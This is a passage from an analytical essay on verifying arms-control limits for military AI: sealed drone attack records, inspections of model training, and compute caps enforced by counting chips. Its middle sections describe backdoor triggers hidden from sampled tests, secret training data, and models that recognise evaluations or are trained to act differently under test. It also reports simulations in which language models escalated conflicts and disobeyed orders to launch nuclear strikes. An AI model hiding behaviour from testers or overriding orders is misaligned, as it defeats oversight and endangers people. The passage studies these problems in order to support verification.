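| The drone fired at 14:02:29, two seconds before the order | The order did not cause the launch | The two clocks disagreed |
| The drone never stored the console's code | The drone was not in contact with the console | Jamming cut the link just after the order |
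| The drone fired, but no console has a record | No registered operator gave the order | Enemy fire destroyed the console |

None of these findings alone would prove that an attack was autonomous, but the scheme does shift the burden of proof. The accused state has to produce a record showing that a human was in control, and it will have trouble explaining repeated losses of such records. Without the scheme, the accuser has to show that no human was in control.

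The number of attacks is less of an obstacle than it might seem. Osborne reports in *Ukraine Uses 80% Drones For Russian Target Strikes* that Ukrainian drones struck more than 800,000 targets in 2025. At one 32-byte hash per target, the organisation's copies for the whole year would take up about 26 megabytes.

The organisation would also need to check only a small sample of attacks. If a share f of the attacks had no valid human order, the chance of finding at least one of them in a random sample of n is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. When f is 1 percent, a sample of 300 attacks gives a 95 percent chance. When f is 0.1 percent, the chance falls to 26 percent, and the organisation would need to sample about 3,000 attacks to raise it to 95 percent. It would probably catch an army that used autonomous attacks regularly, but might miss one that saved them for a few important targets.

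### Unregistered drones and hasty operators

The sample can include only attacks that left a record, so the obvious way to cheat is to use drones that the organisation doesn't know about. Registration helps a little, because soldiers who recover an enemy drone with no glass box have evidence of a violation without having to work out who or what controlled it. But the box may have burned, or the soldiers may have removed it to frame the enemy. Altmann's view of the cost also fits an expensive aircraft better than a quadcopter that costs a few hundred dollars.

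Kallenborn would look for other evidence in the wrecks, such as flight logs, images and missing parts. He warns that military drones may destroy themselves or encrypt their data. Behaviour in battle might also show that no human ordered the attack. Kallenborn and Altmann both mention reactions too fast for a human and swarms too large for a plausible number of operators. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* describes a Chinese mothership drone, the Jiu Tian, that can carry 100 smaller autonomous drones. If ten operators had to approve 100 attacks in one minute, each would have six seconds per target. But Kallenborn notes that drones on pre-programmed routes could look similar, so observers would need to see whether the swarm adapts to events.

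An operator could take six seconds to approve each target that the software suggests, and every attack would still have a valid record. Gubrud and Altmann anticipated this. Under their rules, the commander must have enough information to judge the target without relying on the machine's assessment, and must otherwise hold fire. The operator might also have to take one deliberate action to select a target and another to attack it. Gubrud and Altmann criticised the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons because it required a human to "select" targets without making clear whether the operator had to point at one or could just say "Go".

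The sealed video would be good evidence on this point, since inspectors could see what was on the screen and how long the operator looked at it, which was 21 seconds in the imaginary example. But the treaty would have to define how much thought is enough. The Geneva draft calls for "context-appropriate" human control and doesn't define this. Gubrud and Altmann's standard is clear but very strict, and could rule out much of the target-recognition software that armies now use.

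### When the radio link fails

The scheme dates from 2013, when the typical armed drone was a large American aircraft that fired missiles and came back. It also assumes a working radio link at the moment of attack, and jamming in Ukraine often breaks that link.

Some attacks that AI finishes alone would still fit the scheme. A human normally selects the target for Russia's Lancet, an exploding drone. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a Lancet operator who said he could switch on an AI feature that "takes over" for the final approach. If the console sealed the operator's choice at that moment and sent the code to the drone before the link failed, the record would show that a human had picked the target. The treaty would then need to count this as human control, which seems reasonable since Gubrud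 and Altmann were willing to treat heat-seeking missiles as merely automatic.

Drones that explode on impact are harder to check because they destroy their own glass boxes. Altmann proposes that the drone send its data to the control station just before the attack, so that the station can compute and store both hashes. This removes the independent record on the weapon, which was the main check on the console. It also requires a good link in the last seconds of flight, when the drone may well have none. Altmann acknowledges that someone still has to work out rules for these weapons, which are now among the most common in the war.

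Some longer-range drone attacks fit the rule even less well. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (June 2026) reports the defence ministry's account, in which an operator flies the drone to a designated grid square and the onboard systems then take over navigation and targeting. A sealed record would prove that a human sent the drone to the square. If the software then chose the target, the record would also show a violation of Gubrud and Altmann's rule, and Ukraine could comply only by giving up the method or accepting more losses to jamming.

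Ukraine's rules are unclear. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says that the country prohibits AI in the final stage of intercepting a target, which is hard to reconcile with the ministry's description. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukraine had no formal definition of an autonomous weapon and that its military used "autonomous" and "unmanned" interchangeably. A government would have to settle its rules and definitions before it could declare anything to an inspector.

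### Drones with no operator at all

*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, published by the Institute for the Study of War in June 2025, described Russian and Ukrainian drones as still needing an operator for tasks such as identifying targets. CSIS has since concluded that Russia has probably fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U. Ukrainian specialists who examined captured V2Us found none of the communication parts an operator would need, but they found a computer powerful enough to recognise targets. The drones also appeared to choose targets independently and to coordinate with each other using visual markings.

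The most recent evidence supports CSIS. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, and that Russia hit Kyiv with autonomously guided drones on 2 December 2026. The report does not establish that those drones chose their own targets. An interviewee in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, however, had said earlier that Russian operators still had to determine the target, which the drone then pursued.

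The V2U counts against the claim that only software separates the two kinds of drone, because its hardware made it fairly clear which kind it was. The specialists had its computer and behaviour as evidence, as well as its missing radio. The missing radio alone was not enough, because a cruise missile that flies to fixed coordinates doesn't need a link to an operator either. However, Russia had no reason to disguise the drone, because there was no ban to evade. Under a ban, it could add a cheap radio and never use it.

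The best-known Ukrainian case has much weaker evidence. According to Small Wars Journal, the report that a swarm of ten drones killed Russian soldiers near Bakhmut in 2024 comes from one drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy. Kyiv has not confirmed it. The drones had cut their communications link, and weapons used this way may leave no operator logs or video, so an investigator today has little evidence to examine. Under the sealed-record scheme, the absence of an order for the attack would have counted against Ukraine, but only if inspectors knew the attack had happened.

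### The delay, and what peacetime hides

Altmann expects states to hand over recordings only when they no longer matter to the fighting. That could take months, though probably not much more than a year. Nitze's standard was that a violation must be detected in time to deny the violator the benefit. The scheme would fail that standard in a six-week war. In a war as long as the one in Ukraine, a finding after a year could still affect arms deliveries or sanctions, but an army that suspects the enemy of using autonomous weapons is unlikely to wait that long before using its own.

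The scheme has a bigger gap in peacetime, when there are no attacks to record. An army could equip its registered drones with an autonomous mode, leave it off for years, and switch it on when war begins. Gubrud and Altmann recognised the risk that states would secretly prepare such options, but argued that militarily useful autonomous weapons would need extensive development and testing, which would be difficult to hide. They thought their measures were sufficient for weapons aimed at people and ordinary military targets, but that strategic weapons might need stronger ones.

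The argument about testing has weakened since 2013. Armies now openly test drones that navigate, recognise vehicles and follow them without a link to an operator. The only forbidden step left to test is choosing the target, and a programmer can test that in an office on recorded video.

Altmann's case for acting soon is also dated. In 2024 he thought a preventive ban was still possible because weapons that search an area for targets did not yet exist, apart from early models that may have been used in Libya and Ukraine. He expected this opportunity to last perhaps a few more years, but most of it already seems to be gone, at least in Russia's case.

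The commission's conclusion was still too broad. A state using large, reusable drones with dependable links could give good evidence that humans had ordered its attacks, at modest cost and without showing anyone its software. For cheap exploding drones, the evidence would be weak and the incentive to cheat would be strong. The scheme also cannot cover armed groups that sign no treaties, and Project Ploughshares counts at least nine African countries where such groups have used drones in conflict.

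Altmann suggests that states could begin without a treaty, as a confidence-building measure. They would deposit their hashes with a trusted intermediary. A government accused of an autonomous attack could then publish its recording and have the intermediary confirm that it was authentic. This would help an innocent government clear its name, but a guilty one could withhold the recording because nobody would have the right to ask for it.

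## Inspecting the data and models inside military AI

Sealed attack records would let a treaty organisation check how an army used its drones without anyone reading their software. Reinhold's 2022 proposal takes the opposite approach and has inspectors examine the AI itself. He divides a military AI system into four parts, and a treaty could limit any of them:

- The training data are the examples from which the model learns. States could agree to leave some kinds out, such as pictures of people labelled as targets.
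- The classifiers are the things the system learns to recognise, for example tanks, radars or people. A treaty could permit some and forbid others.
- The trained model turns a new image into an output. A treaty could rule out certain outputs, or stop states from passing the model on.
- The weapon is what the model controls. A treaty could let a model sort photographs for an analyst but not steer a missile.

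Inspectors can look at a weapon, but the other three parts are files on a computer. Reinhold suggests five ways of checking them:

1. Inspectors train a clean model on the data the state has declared, and compare its outputs with those of the model in service.
2. They run test inputs chosen to trigger the forbidden behaviour.
3. The treaty requires explainable models, which show what led to each output.
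4. Observers infer from a system's outputs whether it uses AI at all.
5. Inspectors use one AI to examine another.

The first two are the most promising. An explainable model might highlight the part of a photograph that made it report a tank, but experts do not yet agree on how far to trust such explanations. Inferring AI use from outputs would show only that AI was present, which most treaties would allow. An examining AI could search millions of images for one that makes the inspected model break the rule. Anybody could confirm a violation by running that image again, but if the search found none, each government would have to trust the examiner, and would be unlikely to trust one built by its rival.

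### A system that may tag tanks

Reinhold's own example is a system that may tag tanks but not tanks near people. Suppose that a treaty defines "near" as within 50 metres, and that a state declares 200,000 labelled photographs as its training data. An inspection might go like this:

1. The state gives inspectors access to the photographs, the training program and the model in service, on a closed computer on its own soil.
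2. The inspectors search for photographs in which a tank stands near people but the label still tells the model to tag it.
3. They train a clean model on the declared photographs.
4. They show both models 3,000 new photographs of tanks with people within 50 metres.
5. If the clean model tags 2 of these tanks and the model in service tags 400, the state has probably used other data or altered the model after training.

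This works fairly well because the rule is narrow and an inspector can judge each photograph by eye. But a model can leave out tanks near people only if it can detect people, so the treaty could not also ban models from detecting them. The army could then use the same model to find and attack people by making a small change to the program that reads its outputs.

The inspection would also reveal sensitive information. The photographs show how good the state's cameras are and which vehicles it has photographed. The tests show where the model fails, so an inspector might learn that it misses tanks under a particular kind of netting. The neutron counts taken outside missile canisters revealed nothing comparable about how to defeat the missiles.

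### What 3,000 photographs can establish

Suppose the model in service passes the test, tagging none of the 3,000 tanks. The arithmetic is the same as for sampling attack records. A model that wrongly tagged 1 in 1,000 would have only a 5 percent chance of passing, so inspectors could say with 95 percent confidence that the model wrongly tags fewer than about 1 in 1,000 tanks near people. With n photographs the limit is roughly 3/n, so inspectors would need 30,000 photographs to lower the limit to 1 in 10,000.

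A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may not be low enough. If the army's drones filmed 50,000 tanks near people during a war, a model that failed at just under this rate would wrongly tag almost 50 of them.

The result also holds only for photographs like those in the test. If the inspectors took all 3,000 on summer days, they have learned little about how the model handles snow, smoke or thermal images. They can collect more varied photographs, but deliberate cheating is harder to catch. A state could build in a backdoor by training its model to obey the rule except when a particular mark appears in the image. If 1 photograph in 100,000 happened to contain the mark, a test of 3,000 would have about a 3 percent chance of including at least one. If the mark never occurred naturally, the chance would be practically zero.

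An owner who knew the test photographs in advance could also train the model to pass. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a solution for language models that also keeps the weights secret. The owner first makes a cryptographic commitment to the model, which, like a hash, fixes the weights without revealing them. The inspector chooses the test inputs only after that. The owner runs the model on them and returns the score with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data.

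Liang and colleagues needed 131 seconds to produce a proof for the main operations of a model with 13 billion weights, and the inspector could check it in less than half a second. At that speed, 3,000 proofs would take about four and a half days. That is slow but feasible, and small image models should take less time if engineers adapt the method to them. However, the owner sees the test inputs, so inspectors would need new ones for each inspection. Another limitation is that the proof covers a copy of the model with its weights rounded to whole numbers, which might behave slightly differently from the original.

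Even a perfect test would apply only to the sealed version. Further training takes far less computation than training a model from scratch, so an army at war could produce new versions faster than inspectors could test them.

### Why a clean model never quite matches

Retraining poses a different problem. Even when no one cheats, two training runs on the same data usually produce different weights, because computers keep only a limited number of digits and round after every addition.

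The order of the additions therefore matters. If a computer kept only three digits, 100 + 0.4 would round back to 100, and adding another 0.4 would leave it at 100. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 100.8, which rounds to 101. AI chips split long sums between thousands of parallel units, and different chips combine the parts in different orders, as Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues explain in *OPEN-1B* (2026). The resulting rounding differences grow over a long training run. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), two runs with identical settings can end in meaningfully different models, and a retrained model may get examples wrong that the previous version got right.

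Inspectors therefore have to compare outputs, as Reinhold proposes, and tolerate some disagreement. They could train several compliant models to learn how much the outputs normally vary. If compliant models disagree on about 60 of 3,000 photographs, a violation that changes the output for 400 would stand out, but one that changes it for 10 might not.

Engineers have recently made progress in making AI training exactly repeatable. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* credits the makers of DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese model, with achieving this for their whole training process. But a training run that repeats exactly on its owner's machines may not do so on an inspector's. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) notes that careful developers can reproduce a result on one platform, but generally have no guarantee of doing so on a different type of chip or with a different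 software version.

Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn have closed this gap for a small language model. They fixed the order of every sum, the order of the data and the source of random numbers, so that an ordinary computer can replay any single training step and get exactly the same bits. They also saved the model every 100 steps, so an inspector does not have to start from the beginning. An inspector who repeated a step and got a different result would know something was wrong, without having to allow for small numerical differences.

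This made training about five times as expensive as with standard software. The model has 1.6 billion weights, which is small by current standards, yet training it still took 48 chips nearly a month. The researchers also published all the data, the weights and the training code, which no army would do for a weapon. Armed forces could in principle allow the same replay in a closed room, but they would still have to show inspectors the data for each step the inspectors picked.

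Reinhold's check looks practical for a small model that recognises vehicles, because inspectors could afford to repeat the entire training run, but not for the largest models. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government that repeated every run would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers combined.

### Proving which data went into a model

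Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud looked for a method that requires less computation. They defined a proof of training data as a procedure for convincing an inspector that a given set of data produced a given model. In their version, the developer hands over the data, the code and copies of the model saved at intervals during training. A model is unusually good at predicting examples it has just seen, and this advantage fades later. If the developer claims to have used certain texts between the fifth and sixth saved copies, the inspector can therefore check the sixth copy, which should show the advantage for those texts.

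The developer must also derive the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing one example would change the entire order, so a dishonest developer cannot easily construct a second, harmless dataset that produces the same model.

In experiments on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, the new tests used about 1.3 percent of the computing needed for training. They caught several kinds of forgery, such as joining two unrelated training runs together. But an inspector cannot test whether a model has memorized texts that the developer has kept secret. Large additions of secret text left an unusual jump in the weights, which the inspector could investigate by repeating that part of the training run. Choi and colleagues concede that a modest addition in a few places would escape detection and could be enough to create a backdoor.

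This is a serious gap for arms control because a state trying to hide a forbidden ability would add data rather than leave it out. The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, because nobody knows in advance what data those attempts will produce. Developers now use reinforcement learning extensively for general-purpose models.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, do better on secret additions. Their software takes a quick fingerprint of the weights at every update during training and adds it to a signed record that nobody should be able to alter afterwards. It also replays a random 1 percent of the updates to check that the declared data produced the recorded change. An inspector can use the record to check either that the developer used a particular text or that the developer left it out. They tested the system on models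 with 100 million to 2 billion weights. Training the largest model took at most 19 percent longer.

In tests, researchers almost always detected secret data when there was enough of it to corrupt a model, but they had spread the data evenly over the training run. Replaying 1 percent of the updates has a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of 300 altered updates, but only about a 10 percent chance if the developer altered 10. A state that knew this would put its secret data into as few updates as possible. Inspectors could respond by replaying more updates, which would take more computation.

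A bigger worry is that the practical version relies on a disguised program running on the developer's own computers. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot forge or copy what the program does. They built the system for researchers competing on a public leaderboard, and the assumption may be reasonable there. But an intelligence agency with full control of the machines would have far more time and skill to reverse-engineer the program.

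Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, want to avoid both this kind of trust and the disclosure of secrets. The developer would commit to a private training plan, equipment would observe the traffic between the computers, and zero-knowledge proofs would show that the calculations followed the plan. In June 2026 they estimated that a usable proof of concept was about 36 months away, and they listed 13 unsolved problems. Even if they are right, the proof of concept would arrive in 2029, after the Geneva group is due to finish its text on autonomous weapons.

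### Models without a list of targets

Much of Reinhold's scheme assumes that a military model recognises a fixed set of things. That is still true of many of the small image models that steer drones towards vehicles, but not of the general-purpose models that armed forces are now adopting. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* lists three partnerships that bring such models into military tools: Anduril with OpenAI, Palantir with Microsoft, and Lockheed Martin with Meta.

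A general-purpose model has no separate classifier for tanks that a treaty could forbid. Its developers train it on a very wide range of text and often images, and an officer can then ask it in plain words to find tanks, summarise a report or draft a plan of attack. Limiting the training data would not help much either, because a model can learn what a tank is from encyclopedias and news reports. An army can change what the system does by rewriting its instructions, which takes a minute and leaves the weights and their hash unchanged. Inspectors would therefore have to check the instructions and the surrounding software as well as the model.

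Forbidden behaviour is also harder to define. "Do not tag a tank within 50 metres of people" has a clear answer for each photograph, but "do not recommend dangerous escalation" does not. Fujimoto and Benz cite simulations by Rivera and colleagues (2024), in which five language models played national leaders. All five tended to escalate conflicts, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. Xu and colleagues (2025) tested twelve newer models, some of which disobeyed orders by launching simulated nuclear strikes. Those models are now well out of date, but the experiments show how an inspector might test for escalation. Even a hundred peaceful simulations, though, would be weak evidence of how a model would behave in a real crisis that resembled none of them.

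Another weakness of behavioural tests is that models sometimes behave differently when they detect one. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models records of conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones. The researchers did not test whether models act on this ability. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined also distinguish tests from real use in their internal calculations.

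It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models which say they are being tested mostly behave the same. But it mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to have recognised the test.

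An arms inspector also has to consider deliberate deception. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, so a state could presumably do the same. Help Net Security compares the problem to malware that stays inactive while analysts are watching it. Hua and colleagues could make their model behave in tests as it did with real users by adjusting its internal calculations, but this requires the kind of access to the weights that armies are least likely to grant. Inspectors without that access could try to make the tests realistic, such as by replaying recordings from actual operations, if the army would share them.

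### What Reinhold conceded

Reinhold acknowledged the problem of dual use and did not claim that his checks were ready for a treaty. He wrote that undetectable non-compliance had so far been a "game stopper" for AI arms control.

Research since 2022 has reduced this problem for models that a state declares. An inspector could now test a sealed model without seeing its weights, or replay parts of its training exactly, although nobody has demonstrated either on a weapon in service. But these methods only examine models that the state presents, so a state could pass every inspection and still fight with a second, hidden model trained on other data in another building.

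A treaty could partly deal with this by requiring each weapon to carry an approved model and letting inspectors check a random sample. That would force a cheating state to keep the forbidden model off its weapons until a war began, but the state could then load it quickly.

### What researchers could do about it

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, draw a different conclusion from the lack of reliable methods. Their 2026 position paper argues that AI researchers must take a leading role in arms control research, because diplomats and weapons inspectors cannot solve these technical problems alone. They have three main requests:

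- Researchers should develop tools for verification that several countries can trust, along with precise definitions of forbidden capabilities. Governments would need to agree which weights, code, training data and logs to share, and how to protect them.
- They should study how adversaries can cooperate, including through simulated negotiations between several parties.
- They should look for ways to measure and prevent a gradual loss of human control over military decisions.

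They also want AI researchers to learn how arms control experts think about deterrence and verification, and to meet them regularly. Their model is the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons.

The request for definitions is probably the most useful. The tank example could be tested only because it specified a distance in metres, and engineers can judge better than diplomats which rules are testable. The request for shared tools is harder to meet, because the people who know the models best often work under secrecy rules or for the companies that sell them to armies. Fujimoto and Benz consider the objection that inspections might reveal weaknesses an enemy could exploit. They answer that the parties must accept some compromises, but do not say which secrets a state should be willing to expose.

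They suspect that computing power tracks risk more closely in military AI than in AI generally, and ask researchers to test this. If it does, inspectors could monitor how much computing power goes into military AI and would have less need to look inside the models. The small image models in drones are a difficulty, because a state can train one on a few chips. The idea is more plausible for the largest models, which Reinhold's methods handle worst.

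## Limiting training compute by counting chips and data centres

If a treaty limited computing power, inspectors would not need to examine the models themselves. They would count a state's AI chips and work out how large a model the state could train in a given time. The most detailed proposal of this kind is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation. It contains a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China, with a commentary on each article.

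Scher and colleagues worry mainly about human extinction, not military AI. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and they want to halt work towards it, possibly for decades. But their draft amounts to hard arms control, because it would bind armed forces as well as companies and combines limits with inspections. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for it.

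### The draft agreement

The draft limits the training compute of each model:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is banned.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a state must report the training run in advance and hand over the code and access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing.
- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking.
- For models that already exist when the treaty starts, further training above 10²³ FLOP is banned.

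A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP on training is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by the middle of 2025. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Four of them name a level at which training would be banned, which is 10²⁴ FLOP in one and 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ in the other three.

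The draft also requires any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals.

States would have 120 days to register these groups of chips, giving the chips' location, type, number and, where possible, serial numbers. They would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction, because otherwise a state could declare chips broken and repair them later.

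Two bodies would run the agreement. The Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would decide by consensus. The Coalition Technical Body would keep the register and coordinate inspections. In an emergency, its Director-General could change the thresholds immediately for up to 30 days. The United States and China would also run their own verification programmes, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with them.

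A state that suspected an undeclared site could ask for a challenge inspection. The host would have to grant access within 24 hours of the council's approval, up to 20 times a year. But the council must approve inspections by consensus, so under the current text the United States and China could each veto an inspection on their own soil. Negotiators could fix this fairly easily by adopting the voting rule of the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections. Under that rule, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it.

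### The July 2026 appeal

In July 2026 many employees of the leading AI companies asked for tools that an agreement of this kind would need. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It had 1,134 signatures on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and more than 1,200 the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*). The signatories include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They signed as employees, and the companies did not sign.

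The signatories argue that AI companies may be close to automating their own research, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They do not propose a limit or mention chips, so the appeal shows support for developing the tools but not necessarily for the MIRI draft or anything like it.

Engineers have begun work on some of these tools. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo, a company that builds verification hardware, describes two pilot projects that aim to check what known chips are doing. Koopmanschap and Barten see the same emphasis in the eight proposals they compared, which focus more on controlling declared chips than on finding hidden ones.

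### Why computing power can be counted

The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by its scientific advisers, gives three reasons to build verification around computing power. Developers need it, and the amount used to train the largest models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. The hardware takes up space and uses electricity, so others can detect it. Unlike data or algorithms, chips cannot be copied, so governments can control who has them.

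Very few companies can make the chips. As Koopmanschap and Barten describe the supply chain:

- ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits.
- TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory.
- SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the special high-speed memory.

Inspectors could watch these factories much as American inspectors watched the gates at Votkinsk. The factories also make phone chips, but Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily tell these from AI chips, because AI chips have much more high-speed memory and specialised circuits for multiplying tables of numbers.

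The chip supply chain may not stay narrow, because China is building its own. Inspectors would then need access to Chinese factories as well as Taiwanese ones. Taiwan's diplomatic status is a further complication, but the IAEA already inspects nuclear sites there under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States, even though Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

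### A month on 1,000 chips, or five years on 16

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose it averages 40 percent of that. Over a day of 86,400 seconds, it then does about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 10²⁴ / (3.5 × 10¹⁹), or about 29,000 chip-days, which is about a month on 1,000 chips or five years on 16.

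Scher and colleagues calculate that the training would take two years on 16 chips. They assume that the chips run at 50 percent of their peak speed and use lower-precision numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as higher-precision ones. Few people would want to wait two years for a model, which is one reason the draft limits undeclared chips to 16.

The table uses the 40 percent assumption to show how long sites of different sizes would take to reach the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP and the highest ceiling in the other proposals, 10²⁷ FLOP. The last column summarises what Koopmanschap and Barten think observers could detect from outside if nobody tried to hide the site.

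| H100s | Approximate power | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP | Visible from outside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 9.5 months | Yes |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 8 years | Mostly |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 1 month | 79 years | Often not |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 9.5 months | 790 years | No |
| 16 | 0.016 MW | 5 years | 5,000 years | No |

A state could break a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month at a site too small for satellites to find reliably, so verifying that limit would depend almost entirely on counting the world's chips. To break a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP within a year, it would need about 80,000 chips, and a site of that size is hard to hide. Verification of the higher limit could therefore work even if the count were fairly incomplete.

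The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because other states could not reliably detect them. A similar compromise for AI would set the compute limit high enough that violations could be detected. Scher and colleagues would object that this would allow potentially dangerous models, since nobody can predict how capable a model will be before training it. They chose a low limit to leave a margin for error.

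### Building an inventory

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips rather than relying on a search for secret data centres. Such a search may fail, and several data centres can work together as one, whereas all the chips come through the same narrow supply chain. In the later draft, the count would work roughly like this:

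1. Chip makers, distributors and server companies hand over their sales records for the past few years.
2. Owners declare every group of chips above the limit.
3. Officials compare the two and look for buyers who have declared too little.
4. Inspectors visit the declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to show that none leave.
5. Inspectors follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site.

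Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately. Later, servers around the world might check a chip's location by sending it signals and timing its replies. Signals take time to travel, so a quick reply would show that the chip was near the server. But each chip would identify itself with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the replies. Today's chips probably do not protect their keys well enough to stop a government from extracting them.

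Even a good inventory leaves some chips unaccounted for. If sales records showed that 500,000 H100s had been delivered to a country, owners declared 470,000, and inspectors had certified the destruction of 12,000, then 18,000 would be missing. These might be in broken servers, with buyers who kept no records, or in a secret building. They would make up less than 4 percent of the total, but together they could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under two days. To be sure that fewer than 1,000 chips were missing, inspectors would have to account for 99.8 percent of them.

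No public inventory of AI chips is close to complete. The research group Epoch AI keeps a database of the largest AI data centres and estimates who owns the world's AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips (78 percent) to the company that owns them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners. The data centres it has located contain only about 15 percent of the chips, although it looked only for large sites.

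Governments should be much better at finding chips, since they can demand sales records and send the police to anyone who refuses. These powers help most when a government wants to find the chips on its own territory. If the government is hiding them itself, foreign inspectors have to rely on records from suppliers abroad and on their own searches.

### Searching for undeclared sites

A single H100 uses about as much electricity as an average American home, and a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much as a small city. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists substations, rows of backup generators, and cooling towers with large round fans as signs of a data centre. A similar building surrounded only by trucks and loading areas is probably a warehouse. Images of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee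 showed activity that did not match what had been announced. But analysts cannot see the chips inside, and the study mostly covers sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts.

Cooling is the best clue for detecting smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but need cooling equipment normally found on much larger buildings. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

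Joshua Clymer tested a program that searched satellite images for data centres. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. This is the main evidence that outsiders can find sites with 10,000 chips, and it comes from one study of sites that nobody was known to be hiding. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest using infrared images to find hidden data centres, since a disguised building still has to get rid of its heat. Inspectors could also look for places that use a lot of electricity at a steady rate day and night. Cryptocurrency mines, paper mills and aluminium smelters do this too, and Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every smelter to check that none has become a data centre. Such visits are practical for very large users of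 electricity because there are few of them.

Searching for a hidden data centre is not practical if it uses only 1 megawatt. The figures that Koopmanschap and Barten cite imply between 1,300 and 30,000 data centres of at least that size worldwide, and many other buildings use as much power. If a country had 1,000 suspicious buildings and one contained hidden chips, 20 random inspections a year would have a 2 percent chance of finding that building each year, so inspectors would need a tip.

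Tips could come from several sources. Baker proposed monitoring purchases of the equipment that data centres need besides chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a later report by Baker and several co-authors, also recommends comparing declared data centres with their design plans, as IAEA inspectors do with nuclear plants. This could reveal a hidden room. The MIRI draft would protect whistleblowers from punishment and offer them asylum.

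Construction of a data centre may give other governments the most useful warning. Epoch AI notes that data centres open in stages over months or years, and that satellite images show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs. A site with 10,000 chips could break the 10²⁴ limit in three days, but other governments might have had a year to notice the building. They would have much less warning if the host put the chips in an existing building.

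### How large a hidden site could be

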